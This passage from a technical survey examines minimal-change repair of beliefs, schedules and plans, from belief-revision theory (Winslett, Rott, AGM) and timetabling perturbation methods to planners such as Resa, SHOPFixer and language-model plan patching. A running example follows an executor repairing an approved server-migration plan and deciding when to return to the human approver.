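Constraints don't remove every odd result. In another of Winslett's examples, a television and a birdcage each block one of the two air ducts in a living room, and a magazine and a newspaper lie on the floor. One protected statement is that the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked. A robot then moves the television to the floor. The expected outcome is that everything else stays in place and the room is no longer stuffy, but Winslett's definition also allows the magazine to fly onto the open duct,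 which keeps the duct blocked and the room stuffy. The expected outcome changes two facts about the television, one about the duct and one about the air. The other outcome changes two facts about the television and two about the magazine. The definition allows both because neither set of changes contains the other. Counting the changes wouldn't rule out the odd outcome either, since each set has four. Winslett's remedy is to minimize changes of location before changes in blockage and stuffiness, which leaves only the expected outcome.

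Winslett developed her method to replace an earlier one that kept as many as possible of the statements in a written description of the world. In one of her counterexamples, a newspaper covers one duct and the robot puts the television on the other. If the description lists "the room is not stuffy", the earlier method allows two outcomes, one in which the newspaper moves and one in which the room becomes stuffy. If the description omits this statement, the earlier method allows only the stuffy room, even though the statement still follows from the rest of the description. The earlier method therefore left out facts that were implied but not listed when it chose the smallest change. The action count in plan repair has the same weakness, because it includes changes to the listed steps but not to what those steps achieve together.

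### Whether the standard theory minimizes change

Rott argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that AGM is not a theory of minimal change, although writers on belief revision have often presented it as one. He argues against the maxims that an agent should change as few beliefs as possible and that an agent who has to choose between beliefs should give up the least entrenched one.

Against the first, Rott proves that comparing sets of beliefs can't single out a smallest revision. Suppose K contains ¬p, and let K′ and K″ be two different sets that the agent might adopt after learning p. Each is consistent, contains p and includes all its own consequences. One of them must contain a sentence q that the other lacks. Let K″ be the one that contains q.

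- "¬p or q" is in K, because ¬p is, and in K″, because q is. It can't be in K′, since together with p it would imply q. Here K′ departs from K and K″ doesn't.
- "p and q" is in K″ but in neither K nor K′. Here K″ departs from K and K′ doesn't.

Neither revision makes all the changes to K that the other makes, so by this standard every possible revision is minimal. The AGM postulates do little to narrow the choice. An agent can satisfy all of them by forgetting everything except p and its consequences whenever p contradicts an old belief. For example, an engineer who believed that the drive worked and then learned that it had failed could forget where the server is without violating the postulates. Logicians have since proposed further postulates, compatible with AGM, that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

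The backup example has the same structure as the one Rott uses against the second maxim. The engineer believes that the main drive works, and that if it works, the backup has finished. The first belief is false in situation 2 and the second only in situation 3, so the second is more entrenched. When she learns that the backup is unfinished, she has to give up at least one of them. She moves to situation 3, keeping the less entrenched belief and giving up the more entrenched one. This is reasonable because she is even surer that the spare would have finished the job if the main drive had failed. The maxim fails here because it is based on comparing two beliefs in isolation.

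One reply Rott considers is that minimal change belongs to contraction, where the agent only removes beliefs and a smaller loss is easy to recognize. But the agent then adds p, which brings in new beliefs, and the comparison fails again. Defenders can also cite the theorems showing that every revision satisfying the postulates amounts to choosing the best situations under some ordering. Rott answers that the theorems don't show that "best" means "most similar to what the agent believed before".

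A more ambitious reply is to treat the entrenchment ranking as part of the agent's state and change the ranking as little as possible too. But this gives recent information too little weight. For example, an agent who learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird stops believing that Fred is red.

Keeping as many beliefs as possible can force new opinions on an agent, which is a problem for the last reply, that only the loss of true beliefs matters. An agent who believed ¬p also believed "¬p or q" for every q, because ¬p implies it. If the agent then accepts p and keeps as many of these beliefs as possible, the agent must take a position on every question, including many on which the agent had none.

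These answers seem right about AGM as a general theory, though Rott is careful not to claim that agents should be less conservative. Dalal's method satisfies the AGM postulates and does minimize the number of changed facts. But many other methods also satisfy the postulates, so the postulates alone don't determine the choice to count facts.

### From beliefs to plans

Rott's first proof does not apply to plans because it depends on belief sets that contain all their own consequences, and a plan is just a list of steps. In the server example, R1's changes are a proper subset of R2's, so R1 is closer to the approved plan whether one counts changed steps or compares sets of them. The comparison therefore works for plans, but the problem is that it picks R1, the repair without a second copy.

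Entrenchment applies only loosely to plans. An approver can rank the steps of a plan by importance, but the value of a step often depends on the others. For example, checking the tape is very useful, but only after a tape backup.

Ties are also harder to handle in plans than in beliefs. Dalal holds that when several revisions are equally good, the agent shouldn't pick one arbitrarily, and suggests keeping what they have in common. This is cautious for beliefs, since the agent remains undecided about the rest. But an executor has to know which steps to run, and the steps that two good repairs share may not make a good repair. Suppose one repair backs up server A to a disk and checks it, and another does the same with a different disk. Both have an action-count distance of 4, and both keep a second copy. The steps they share are exactly those of R1, which doesn't keep a second copy.

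The distinction between revision and update is useful to the approver as well as the executor. If the tape drive broke after the approval, the engineer approved a plan that was sound at the time. If the drive was already broken, she approved the plan on a false premise, and other parts of it based on the same inventory or status report may also be wrong. Replacing only the tape steps deals with the first case but could miss another error in the second.

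Protected statements carry over to plan repair most directly, since an approver can make a requirement binding on every repair, however small. In a variant of belief revision that David Makinson proposed, the agent never changes its core beliefs and rejects any new information that contradicts them. But an executor can't reject the fact that the tape drive is broken. If no repair within its power provides a second checked copy, it has to leave server A alone and go back to the engineer.

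## Changing a schedule as little as possible

A schedule gives each task a time and the people, rooms or machines it needs. The list of tasks is usually fixed, so a repair seldom changes anything but when and where the tasks happen. Schedule repair is therefore a narrower problem than plan repair, and researchers have solved it for real timetables with thousands of classes.

### The minimal perturbation problem

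A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain without violating any constraint. In a university timetable, each class can be a variable, and each combination of a time and a room can be a value. One constraint is that two classes can't use the same room at once.

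Suppose no two of three meetings can share a day, and meeting 1 is scheduled for Monday, meeting 2 for Tuesday and meeting 3 for Wednesday. The requirements then change so that meeting 2 has to come before meeting 1, and meetings 1 and 3 have to share a day. Meetings 2 and 3 still need different days. Three schedules satisfy the new constraints.

| Meeting 1 | Meeting 2 | Meeting 3 | Meetings that move |
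|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Tuesday | Wednesday | 1 |
| Wednesday | Monday | Wednesday | 2 |
| Tuesday | Monday | Tuesday | 3 |

A solver that ignores the old schedule and tries the earliest days first will find the last of these, which moves every meeting. The minimal perturbation problem is to find the solution closest to the old assignment. Distance is usually the Hamming distance, the number of variables whose value changes. *Hybrid search for minimal perturbation in Dynamic CSPs* (Zivan, Grubshtein and Meisels, 2011) uses the same example with the numbers 1 to 3 instead of days.

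Roman Barták, Tomáš Müller and Hana Rudová published a more general definition in 2004, and Müller (2005), in *Constraint-based Timetabling*, explains it in detail. A minimal perturbation problem has four parts:

Π = (Θ, Θ′, F, α)

Θ is the original problem, Θ′ is the changed one, and α is the old assignment. F matches the variables of the old problem to those of the new one. Old variables without a match were removed from the problem, and new variables without a match were added. If β is an assignment for the new problem, the distance set W(α, β) contains every old variable v whose value under α differs from the value of F(v) under β.

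In Müller's example, the old assignment is a = 1 and b = 3. Variable a is then removed and d is added, and b, c and d must all have different values. The possible values are 1 or 3 for b, 1 to 3 for c, and 2 or 3 for d. Two of the three solutions change b to 1. The third keeps b = 3 and sets c = 1 and d = 2, so its distance set is empty and it is the closest to the old assignment.

The definition also covers problems that have no complete solution. It ranks assignments first by how many variables have a value, then by the size of the distance set. This order matters because a variable left without a value doesn't count towards the distance.

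In the server move, suppose each of the six approved steps is a variable, and the backup and its check can each use either the tape or the disk. After the tape drive fails, R1 leaves two variables without a value and has distance 0. R2 gives all six a value and has distance 2. R2 ranks higher because it assigns more variables, whereas the action count favoured R1. But this ranking assumes that the backup has to happen. If the changed problem omits the two backup steps because the goal doesn't require them, R1 is complete and still has distance 0.

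### Searching for the closest schedule

The most direct method works like Dalal's method for revising beliefs. It tries changing one variable, then two, and so on, so the first solution it finds changes as few variables as possible. Ran (2003) describes a version that uses the constraints to rule out values that can't lead to a solution. The method works well when a disturbance affects tasks individually, as when a machine becomes unavailable, because it is obvious which tasks have to change. If a new constraint links two tasks, either might have to change, and the search has to try both. The number of combinations also grows quickly as more tasks have to change. A schedule of 30 meetings contains 435 pairs and 142,506 groups of five.

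Zivan and colleagues start from the observation that only the old values affect the distance. A variable either keeps its old value or adds 1, whatever its new value is. Their hybrid search therefore alternates between two phases. The first looks for a large set of old values that are compatible with one another. The second fixes those values and uses an ordinary solver to test whether the other variables can take values that complete the schedule. With the three meetings, the search goes as follows:

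1. The first phase keeps meeting 1 on Monday. Neither of the other old days is compatible with this, since meeting 2 would come too late and meeting 3 would be on a different day.
2. The second phase tries to find new days for meetings 2 and 3. It fails because no available day comes before Monday.
3. The first phase gives up Monday for meeting 1. It keeps meeting 2 on Tuesday and meeting 3 on Wednesday, which are compatible.
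4. The second phase puts meeting 1 on Wednesday. This completes the schedule with one change.
5. A better repair would have to change nothing. The first phase finds no set of old values large enough, and the search ends.

The search can abandon a set of old values before testing it. Suppose the set keeps the old values of k of the n variables, and at most s more could be added. Then at least n − (k + s) variables must change. If this number reaches the best distance found so far, extending the set cannot improve on that distance. Two remaining old values that conflict with each other add only 1 to s, since at most one of them can be kept.

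With 30 meetings and ten time slots, there are 10³⁰ possible schedules but only about a billion ways to choose which meetings keep their slots. The second phase may still be slow because it has to solve an ordinary constraint problem for each choice it tries.

Zivan and colleagues compared methods by counting constraint checks, each of which tests whether two values are compatible. They first used random problems with 20 variables and changed 1% of the constraints. When the closest solution was more than two changes away, the method that tries one change, then two, needed almost ten times as many checks as the hybrid search. At five changes or more, it didn't finish in a reasonable time.

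They then scheduled 30 meetings in ten slots and compared the hybrid search with an earlier method that considers all the values of every variable while minimizing the distance. When they lengthened the travel times between some meetings, the earlier method needed about a thousand times as many checks as the hybrid search. When they instead added people who had to attend two meetings, it needed up to ten thousand times as many. The closest schedule was on average one change away after they added one person and 3.32 changes away after they added ten, but the hybrid search's work hardly grew.

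On the larger random problems, the hybrid search needed at most about ten times as many checks as a solver that accepted any valid solution, and sometimes needed fewer than that solver. Finding the closest repair was therefore practical in these tests, but the largest problem had only 60 variables, and the worst case remains computationally hard.

### Moving tasks in time

The Hamming distance counts a five-minute delay and a five-day delay as the same change. Hani El Sakkout and Mark Wallace instead minimized the total shift in the tasks' start and end times. Their method, probe backtrack search (2000), uses linear programming, which quickly finds the best values for a set of quantities when the objective and all the constraints are linear.

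A shift |t − t₀| from an old time t₀ to a new time t isn't linear, but one can replace it with a quantity d that must satisfy

d ≥ t − t₀ and d ≥ t₀ − t

and then minimize the sum of all the d's. Rules such as "painting starts after welding ends" are already linear. Resource limits are the difficult part. If two jobs need the same machine, either can go first, and linear programming can't handle this "either–or" directly.

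Probe backtrack search begins without the resource limits. *Using Values Returned from the Linear Optimum*, part of the guide to the ECLiPSe constraint programming system, describes the procedure. The linear solver computes start times, and the program calculates how many tasks would be running at each moment. If there are too many at once, the program picks two tasks from the busiest moment, requires one to finish before the other starts, and runs the linear solver again. If this doesn't produce a workable schedule, it goes back and tries a different order.

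Suppose a workshop has two welding machines. Job A runs from 9 to 12, job B from 10 to 12 and job C from 1 to 3. One machine breaks before work starts. The first proposal is the old schedule, in which A and B overlap. Putting A before B moves B to noon, a shift of two hours, but B now overlaps C. Putting B before C moves C to 2 o'clock, which brings the total shift in start times to three hours. If C goes before B instead, B can't start until 3 o'clock, a shift of five hours. Putting B before A shifts start times by at least three hours, even ignoring C, so it can't improve on the three-hour repair.

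Minimising the total shift moves two jobs by a combined three hours, while minimising the Hamming distance moves only B, by five hours. The better choice depends on whether people mind more about being rescheduled at all or about how long they wait.

### University timetables

Müller worked on Purdue University's timetable for large lecture rooms, which covered more than 800 classes, about 50 rooms and almost 30,000 students. His program places classes one at a time. If a new placement conflicts with earlier ones, the program removes those classes and places them again later. It also records which choices have caused conflicts. To stay close to an existing timetable, it favours each class's old time and room. It can handle a timetable of this size, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest repair.

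To test repairs, Müller took a finished timetable and barred between 10 and 100 randomly chosen classes from their old placements. The program had ten minutes for each of 100 runs. With its best settings, it placed every class in every run. On average, it made 55 forced changes and moved about 12 further classes. With a weaker preference for the old timetable, it made about 31 further changes. Satisfaction with times and rooms fell as the number of forced changes rose.

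The measure of distance also changed when the timetable became public. Before publication, Purdue's first priority was to change the times of as few classes as possible. Afterwards, it was to avoid new clashes for students, and then to change times for as few students as possible. Changes of room didn't matter much at either stage. Students make commitments once they have seen the timetable, so moving a class becomes more disruptive.

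Phillips, Walker and colleagues (2017) solved a similar problem at the University of Auckland, described in *Integer programming for minimal perturbation problems in university course timetabling*. They used integer programming, which resembles linear programming but can require whole-number answers, such as a 1 if a class uses a certain room at a certain time and a 0 if it doesn't. A single program for the whole timetable could have millions of these variables, so they started with a small neighbourhood of classes, times and rooms around each class that had lost its place. If the solver proved that no more classes could be placed in the neighbourhood, they enlarged it. Otherwise, they placed as many classes as possible with the least disruption. The penalty for moving a class was 1 point for each hour and 2 for each day, and the penalty for changing only the room was almost zero.

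In one test with about 5,000 weekly class hours, the university lost two rooms that held 52 of them. The program found a place for all 52 in about six seconds. It changed the times of 38 class hours, 33 of them by a single hour. In a harder case, it took 33 seconds to place 110 class hours. Each step finds the best repair within the neighbourhood it searches, but the method fixes problems one after another, so the total disruption may not be the smallest possible.

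Another test shows that a small repair can disrupt courses' regular hours. Enrolment rose from 269 to 500 students in an introductory law course and from 320 to 500 in a sociology course, so their five weekly lectures needed larger rooms. The least disruptive repair moved six lectures by one hour each, but law and two other courses then no longer met at the same hour every day. When Phillips and colleagues added a penalty for losing a regular hour, the program moved all three law lectures from noon to 1 o'clock, and every course kept its regular hour. This repair moved seven lectures by an hour and one to another day, scoring 9 points for disruption instead of 6.

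A repair can also disrupt people who had nothing to do with the original disturbance. In the first of these repairs, the law course's Friday lecture stayed at noon, and a statistics lecture moved an hour earlier to make space. Phillips and colleagues suggest that future versions should also consider how fairly a repair spreads the disruption.

### Nervous schedules and match-up

In the 1970s, planning software began to recalculate whole production schedules after every change, so a small change in demand could move orders throughout the factory and at its suppliers. Manufacturers called this problem schedule nervousness.

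For example, a factory has 20 pumps in stock, sells 20 a week and makes each batch large enough for four weeks. Its batches are due in weeks 2, 6 and 10. A customer then orders one extra pump for week 1. The stock is now one pump short, so the software moves the batches to weeks 1, 5 and 9, along with the orders for their parts. Delivering the extra pump in week 2 would have left the batches and part orders unchanged.

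A common remedy is to freeze the next few weeks of the schedule, so that the software can change only what comes later. This protects people who have already started preparing, but it doesn't help when a machine breaks during the frozen period.

In match-up scheduling, which James Bean, John Birge and colleagues described in 1991, a factory follows its schedule until something goes wrong, reschedules only the work up to a chosen time, and then returns to the old schedule. Suppose a machine has jobs from 8 to 10, 10 to 12, 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, and is out of order until 9:30. The first two jobs start an hour and a half late. The free hour at noon absorbs most of the delay, so the third starts only half an hour late, and the last starts at 4 as planned. To catch up by 1 o'clock, the factory would have to move half an hour of work to another machine. An earlier match-up time protects more of the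 schedule but leaves less time to make up the delay.

Match-up works only if the schedule has enough slack. *Robust Parallel Machine Scheduling* (2025) distinguishes between quality robustness, which means that the work still meets its deadline after a disturbance, and solution robustness, which means that every task still starts at its original time. Slack can protect either one. If a machine's day still ends at 6 but three of its four jobs start late, the schedule has shown only quality robustness.

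Match-up helps an approver by keeping the later part of the plan exactly as they approved it. This offers only limited reassurance, because R1 and R2 both rejoin the approved server plan at step 3, but only R2 has produced a checked backup by then.

### Trading stability for quality

The schedule closest to the original may be a poor one. In an example adapted from *Minimal Perturbation in University Timetabling with Maximum Satisfiability* (Lemos, Monteiro and Lynce, 2020), two classes occupy the two best time slots, and the first class can no longer use its slot. Swapping the classes gives the best timetable but moves both, while moving only the first class puts it in a worse slot.

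Müller combines the two aims in a single score to minimize:

h = (1 − w) × f + w × g

where f is the cost of the new timetable's shortcomings, g is the penalty for changes, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on stability. Another option is to calculate the Pareto front, which contains the timetables that no other timetable beats on one aim without doing worse on the other. Someone can then choose among them with the costs in view.

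Keeping a repaired schedule close to the original can add little or no production time. *SLAB* (2026) studies factories that make building modules, using a scheduling program trained by reinforcement learning. It compares this program with a conventional solver that minimizes total production time plus a penalty for each changed operation. Both repaired the same disrupted schedules for 30 orders of ten modules. After a required waiting time doubled, the learned program lengthened production by 5.2% and changed 29.0 operations on average. With a penalty of half an hour per change, the solver lengthened it by 5.1% and changed only 8.9. After a machine breakdown, any positive penalty kept the old schedule almost intact without lengthening production. Many schedules were apparently equally fast, so even a tiny penalty was enough to select one close to the original. The solver took up to 2.7 seconds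 to find an optimal schedule, while the learned program took about half a second.

Hospitals have a more direct reason to limit changes, because nurses may have to agree to them. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) also cites the effort of reviewing a new roster. The hospital's system keeps existing shifts where it can while it looks for the best roster, but it doesn't guarantee the fewest changes. That may be fine when a head nurse will read the result anyway, but the guarantee matters more under a distance budget. An approximate search can miss a repair that fits the budget, so the executor may interrupt the approver unnecessarily. With an exact search, the executor has to ask only when no such repair exists.

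## How planners repair a failed plan

Unlike a scheduler, a planner also has to decide which actions belong in the plan, so it has many more possible repairs to search. Most methods find a repair quickly but don't guarantee that it is the closest to the original plan, although one method does.

### Removing and adding actions

Many planners start with an empty plan and add actions until it works. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt turn such a planner into a repair program by starting it from the failed plan and letting it remove actions as well as add them. At each step, the program checks whether the current plan works and, if it doesn't, removes or adds actions. It keeps a record of the partial plans it has tried so that it doesn't try them again.

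The difficulty is choosing which actions to remove. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible sets to remove, so van der Krogt and de Weerdt's own method considers only sets at the edges of the plan. Each set starts with an action that relies on the starting state, or with one whose effects belong to the goal or serve no later action. The method grows each set inwards, one causal link at a time, and merges sets that overlap. It scores the plan that would remain after removing each set, using the planner's usual heuristic, which is a quick estimate of the work remaining. It then removes the set with the best score and completes the plan by adding actions only. If this fails, it tries the other sets of that size and then larger ones.

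In the server move, removing a single step doesn't repair the plan. Removing only the tape backup leaves the tape check with nothing to check, and removing only the check leaves the backup without a working drive. At the next size, the two tape steps form one set and steps 3 to 6 form the other. Removing the tape steps leaves a plan that already works, so the method returns R1, the repair without a second copy, and adds no new steps.

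Van der Krogt and de Weerdt built their method into an existing planner by adding about 2,700 lines of code to its 21,000. They tested it on more than 250 problems about robots moving balls between rooms, deliveries, and rockets carrying passengers, each with a few changes to the starting state or the goal. Repair was faster than replanning in all but a few cases, and replanning sometimes found no plan within the 200-second limit. On one delivery problem, however, the heuristic was misleading during repair, and the planner had to backtrack 228 times instead of 45.

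They also compared it with an older repair program, GPG, which cuts out the part of the plan between the inconsistent actions and searches for new actions to replace it. If it finds none, it cuts out a larger part and tries again. GPG took two to four times as long on average, except on the rocket problems, where it was about twice as fast.

The repaired plans were slightly longer than plans made from scratch. Suppose a robot's plan takes a ball from room A to room B, and the goal changes to room C. The method keeps the old steps and adds three more to pick the ball up in B, move to C and drop it there. Removing the old steps would mean adding four, because the rest of the plan leaves the robot in B and it would first have to go back to A. As a result, the robot puts the ball down in B and immediately picks it up again.

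Some repair systems only add actions. O-Plan, a planning system from the 1990s, checks the effects of every action during execution. If a later action needs an effect that didn't occur, O-Plan stops, inserts a ready-made repair such as changing a flat tyre, and resumes the plan. It can't recover from every failure, but it never drops an approved step. Given a routine for replacing a tape drive, it would keep both copies of the data in the server move.

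### Local search from the old plan

Fox and colleagues based their repair program, LPG-adapt, on a local-search planner called LPG. LPG works on a draft of the whole plan, which can have flaws, such as an action whose precondition no earlier action supplies. It picks one flaw at a time and compares the small changes that would remove it. For a missing precondition, it can insert an action that supplies the fact or delete the action that needs it. It estimates how much work each change would leave and usually makes the one that would leave the least. Occasionally it picks a change at random, which helps it escape dead ends. LPG-adapt starts with the old plan as its draft and also penalizes changes that move the draft away from that plan.

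Fox and colleagues found that this method kept more of the old plan than replanning did and could also find a working plan more efficiently. In their tests, disturbances occurred only before execution began. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) extended the program to handle disturbances during execution. Goldman and colleagues tested it and their own program, SHOPFixer, on over 700 problems in three domains. Repair again required less computation than replanning and preserved more of the plan.

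Goldman and colleagues also introduced another measure of plan distance. A file-compression program needs less space for two similar texts together than for two unrelated ones. If C is the compressed length of a text, and ππ′ is the old plan followed by the new one, the normalized compression distance is

NCD(π, π′) = [C(ππ′) − min(C(π), C(π′))] / max(C(π), C(π′))

Replacing the truck throughout a delivery plan gives a large action count but a small compression distance, because the texts of the two plans are nearly the same. Measured by compression distance, SHOPFixer's repairs were more consistently stable than the extended LPG program's.

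### Finding the closest repair

LPG-adapt can miss the closest repair because it judges one change at a time. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presented the first method that guarantees a plan at the minimum distance, measured by the action count. Saetti and Scala later described this method, Resa, more fully. Resa translates the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem whose lowest-cost plan is the closest repair, and leaves the search to any planner that minimizes cost.

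| What the new plan does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Uses an action from the old plan | 0 |
| Uses an action that is not in the old plan | 1 |
| Uses an old action more often than the old plan did | 1 |
| Leaves out an action from the old plan | 1 |

The last cost needs a special device, since planners attach costs to actions and leaving something out is not an action. Resa therefore adds a marker fact dᵢ for each step i of the old plan and requires every marker to be true at the end:

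G′ = G ∧ d₁ ∧ d₂ ∧ … ∧ dₙ

where G is the original goal. Planning then has two stages. In the first, the planner builds the new plan, and reusing step i costs nothing and makes dᵢ true. The planner then takes a "switch" action, after which no real action is possible. In the second stage, it can make each missing marker true only by an artificial "give-up" action that costs 1. Resa also counts how often each old action has occurred, so that extra repetitions cost 1.

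In the server example, R1 reuses steps 3 to 6, which adds nothing to its total, and needs two give-up actions for the tape steps, which add 1 each, for a total of 2. R2 also needs those two actions, but it backs up to a disk instead, so the disk backup and the disk check add 1 each, for a total of 4. These totals match the action count, so the planner chooses R1.

The executor should give Resa only the steps that remain. Suppose the tape drive works, the executor finishes the tape backup and check, and then the copy to B fails. If the executor gives Resa the whole approved plan, repeating the two tape steps adds nothing to the new plan's cost, but leaving them out adds 2. A planner that minimizes cost will therefore prefer to repeat the backup.

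Pozanco and colleagues' method for minimizing disruption uses a similar device. Once the planner reaches the goal, it has to check every fact, and each fact that differs from the starting state adds a penalty. Resa checks the steps of a plan this way instead of facts about the world.

Saetti and Scala tested Resa on domains from the 2018 International Planning Competition. They changed each problem's starting state by carrying out one, two or five random actions, and used the shortest plan from the competition as the old plan. They report 694 repair problems, though their tables list 672. Each planner had half an hour per problem.

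The table shows the results for Delfi, the competition's best planner for finding lowest-cost plans. "Replanning" here means finding the lowest-cost plan for the changed problem. The distances are averages over the problems that Delfi solved both ways.

| Domain | Problems | Solved by replanning | Solved with Resa | Distance after replanning | Distance with Resa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola (farming game) | 48 | 39 | 13 | 28.5 | 5.2 |
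| Caldera (network intrusion) | 45 | 39 | 45 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Data-Net (processing data across servers) | 48 | 39 | 48 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Nurikabe (painting puzzle) | 42 | 36 | 18 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Settlers (building an economy) | 30 | 25 | 27 | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Spider (card game) | 51 | 29 | 34 | 37.5 | 10.4 |
| Termes (robots stacking blocks) | 54 | 36 | 37 | 28.9 | 0.7 |
| All | 318 | 243 | 222 | | |

Resa's plans were much closer to the old ones in every domain. In Caldera the distance was 0, so the old actions still sufficed, perhaps in a different order. Replanning solved 21 more problems overall, but only because of its results in Agricola and Nurikabe.

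The size of the disturbance also mattered. After one random action, Delfi solved 83 problems with Resa and 82 by replanning. After two actions it solved 75 and 82, and after five it solved 71 and 79. A simpler planner solved more problems with Resa than by replanning after one or two actions, but fewer after five. Saetti and Scala suggest that as the disturbance grows, the old actions become less relevant and reusing them hinders the planner.

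The guarantee holds only if the planner finds the cheapest plan. Saetti and Scala also ran LAMA, a faster planner, and stopped it at the first plan it found. On a partly different set of 354 problems, LAMA solved 250 with Resa and 247 by replanning. Resa's plans were closer to the old ones than replanning's in six of the seven domains. In the seventh, Termes, where the old plans were very long, the average distance from the old plan was 1,028 with Resa and 683 after replanning.

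The comparison with LPG-adapt covers only three domains because LPG-adapt can't handle a feature of the other four. In these three, LPG-adapt solved 118 of 150 problems, while Delfi with Resa solved 98 but found repairs closer to the original plan. In Agricola the average distance was 18 for Delfi and 110 for LPG-adapt, so an executor that relied on LPG-adapt and had a distance budget of 50 would often have to interrupt the approver. On the Termes problems given to LAMA, LPG-adapt's average distance was 0.74, while LAMA's was 1,028 even though it had the full half-hour to improve its plans.

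Saetti and Scala also extended Resa to find the plan closest to any one of several old plans. An approver could examine a few alternatives in advance and let the executor stay close to whichever suits the new circumstances. The search gets harder with more old plans. Delfi solved 222 problems with one old plan, 196 with two and 181 with five.

### Repairing a hierarchy of tasks

The planners described so far receive a goal and a list of possible actions. A hierarchical planner instead receives tasks to carry out and methods for breaking each task into smaller ones. It applies these methods until only actions are left. The result is a tree, with the original tasks at the top and the actions of the plan at the bottom.

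The server move could have three tasks: secure the data, move the service and retire A. One method for securing the data is to back up A to tape and check the tape, and another uses a disk instead. When the tape drive fails, the planner goes back to the smallest task that contains the failed step, "secure the data", and tries the other method, which produces R2. It can't produce R1, because it has to carry out every task on the list, even one that the final state doesn't require. The order of the tasks also rules out checking the tape after erasing A.

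R2 is therefore the planner's choice, however far it is from the approved plan. This result depends on how the methods are written. A method can have no steps. For example, a standard satellite-planning domain has an empty method for calibrating an instrument, which applies when the instrument needs no calibration. A similar "no backup needed" method for securing the data would make R1 possible again.

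*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* examines three programs that repair hierarchical plans and proves that they use different definitions of a repair.

SHOPFixer records causal links as it plans. When a disturbance makes a fact false, it uses the links to find the first task that relied on that fact, often before any action has failed. It then replans from the task above that one, and if this doesn't work, it goes back to an earlier decision that could have caused the problem. It never changes steps the executor has already carried out.

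IPyHOPPER repairs plans without using causal links. It replans from the task that produced the failed action and moves up the tree if none of that task's methods work. It then simulates the rest of the plan and repairs any further failure in the same way.

Rewrite, which Daniel Höller and colleagues published in 2020, translates the repair into a new planning problem, as Resa does. The new plan must begin with exactly the steps already carried out, and the methods must allow the whole sequence for the original tasks. Rewrite does not otherwise keep the new plan close to the old one.

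These rules matter when a task fails halfway. Suppose a company can pay an invoice by bank transfer or by card, and each method ends with recording the payment. The transfer goes through, but the executor can't record it. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can then restart the task with the card method and pay the invoice twice, unless a precondition forbids it. Rewrite rejects this plan because no method includes both a transfer and a card charge.

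Rewrite can also reject a harmless repair. In one test problem, a satellite calibrates an instrument and turns towards its target, and then the instrument loses its calibration. The other programs add a second calibration. Rewrite finds no solution because the methods always put an observation between two calibrations.

SHOPFixer is stricter than IPyHOPPER because it also checks the conditions for using a method. For example, a method for moving the service might require that no customers are online, even if none of its actions require this. If customers log on before the move starts, SHOPFixer looks for a repair, while IPyHOPPER continues because every action can still run. SHOPFixer is therefore safer for an approver who relies on such conditions.

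The researchers tested the programs with 50 random disturbances for each of 70 problems, and allowed five minutes per repair.

| | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must hold after a repair | Remaining actions and methods can be used from the current state | Remaining actions can run from the current state | Methods allow the executed and remaining steps as one plan |
| Can it restart a half-finished task? | Yes | Yes | Only if the methods allow the whole sequence |
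| Satellite (1,000 runs) | All solved | All solved | 60–85% solved, leaving out runs that needed no repair |
| Rovers (1,000 runs) | 973 solved | 925 solved | 902 solved |
| Openstacks, a manufacturing problem (1,500 runs) | All solved | 1,455 solved | All solved |

Most of Rewrite's failures came from its strict definition of a repair. In 91 of its 98 failures on the Rovers problems, it proved that no repair meeting that definition existed. IPyHOPPER more often ran out of time. It was usually the fastest on small problems, while SHOPFixer did better on large ones. Rewrite was generally the slowest. It did well on Openstacks partly because the researchers had added an action that resets an order, without which many disturbances would have been impossible to repair. The study compared success and speed, so it doesn't show which program changes a plan the least.

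### Repair by language models

AI agents based on language models usually write their plans as text. Many revise the whole plan after a failure, but some newer systems try to change only part of it. *PLAN-AND-PATCH* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems, PIVOT and ContextFlow, which keep the validated part of the plan and rewrite the rest. Another, Atomic Task Graph, represents the plan as a network and replaces only the affected part.

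In Plan-and-Patch, one model writes a plan with marked steps and subgoals, and another carries it out. If the attempt fails, the second model reads the record, selects the steps to change and explains why. The first model then fills in those steps while the text before and after them stays fixed. For example, a plan for putting two bars of soap in a cabinet sent the agent to look for soap on the countertop. The repair sent the agent to the toilet instead and left seven other steps unchanged.

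Kumar and colleagues used two kinds of language model to write and repair plans. An ordinary model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with blanks and can fill in many at once, using the text on both sides. Both models had eight billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

In the main tests, the models planned simulated household tasks and crafting tasks that required combining ingredients in the right order. When the model that had carried out the plan also chose which steps to change, repair succeeded for 17% of 175 failed plans with the diffusion model and 21% with the ordinary one. The rates rose to 29% and 30% when a stronger model chose the steps with the help of a correct plan, so finding the faulty steps was a large part of the problem.

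Many of the failed plans may not have needed repair. In the household tasks, 103 of the 106 steps where researchers could locate a failure were identical to steps in the correct plan. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced the small model in carrying out the original plans, success rose from about 45% to 95% in the household tasks and from about 65% to 94% in the crafting tasks. The low repair rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a current agent would repair a plan.

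The diffusion model did better when it only had to fill a gap. Kumar and colleagues blanked out parts of correct travel and scheduling plans and asked both models to restore a valid plan. Neither model had special training on these problems. The diffusion model succeeded in 53.7% of cases and the ordinary model in 27.0%.

They also checked whether repairs left completed steps unchanged, using 142 failed attempts in which the agent had finished at least one step. The stronger model chose what to change.

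| Repaired plans that were readable and kept every completed step unchanged | Diffusion model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (104 attempts) | 40% | 38% |
| Crafting tasks (38 attempts) | 55% | 74% |

The method can't alter text outside the selected steps, so when a readable plan lost a completed step, that step must have been selected. Losing the step did no harm in the tests, because the agent carried out each repaired plan from the beginning in a fresh copy of the task. An agent in the middle of a real task can't start over, so a plan that changes its completed steps may no longer fit the current situation. SHOPFixer avoids this problem by locking the completed steps before it searches for a repair.

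## Why the closest repair can be as hard to find as a new plan

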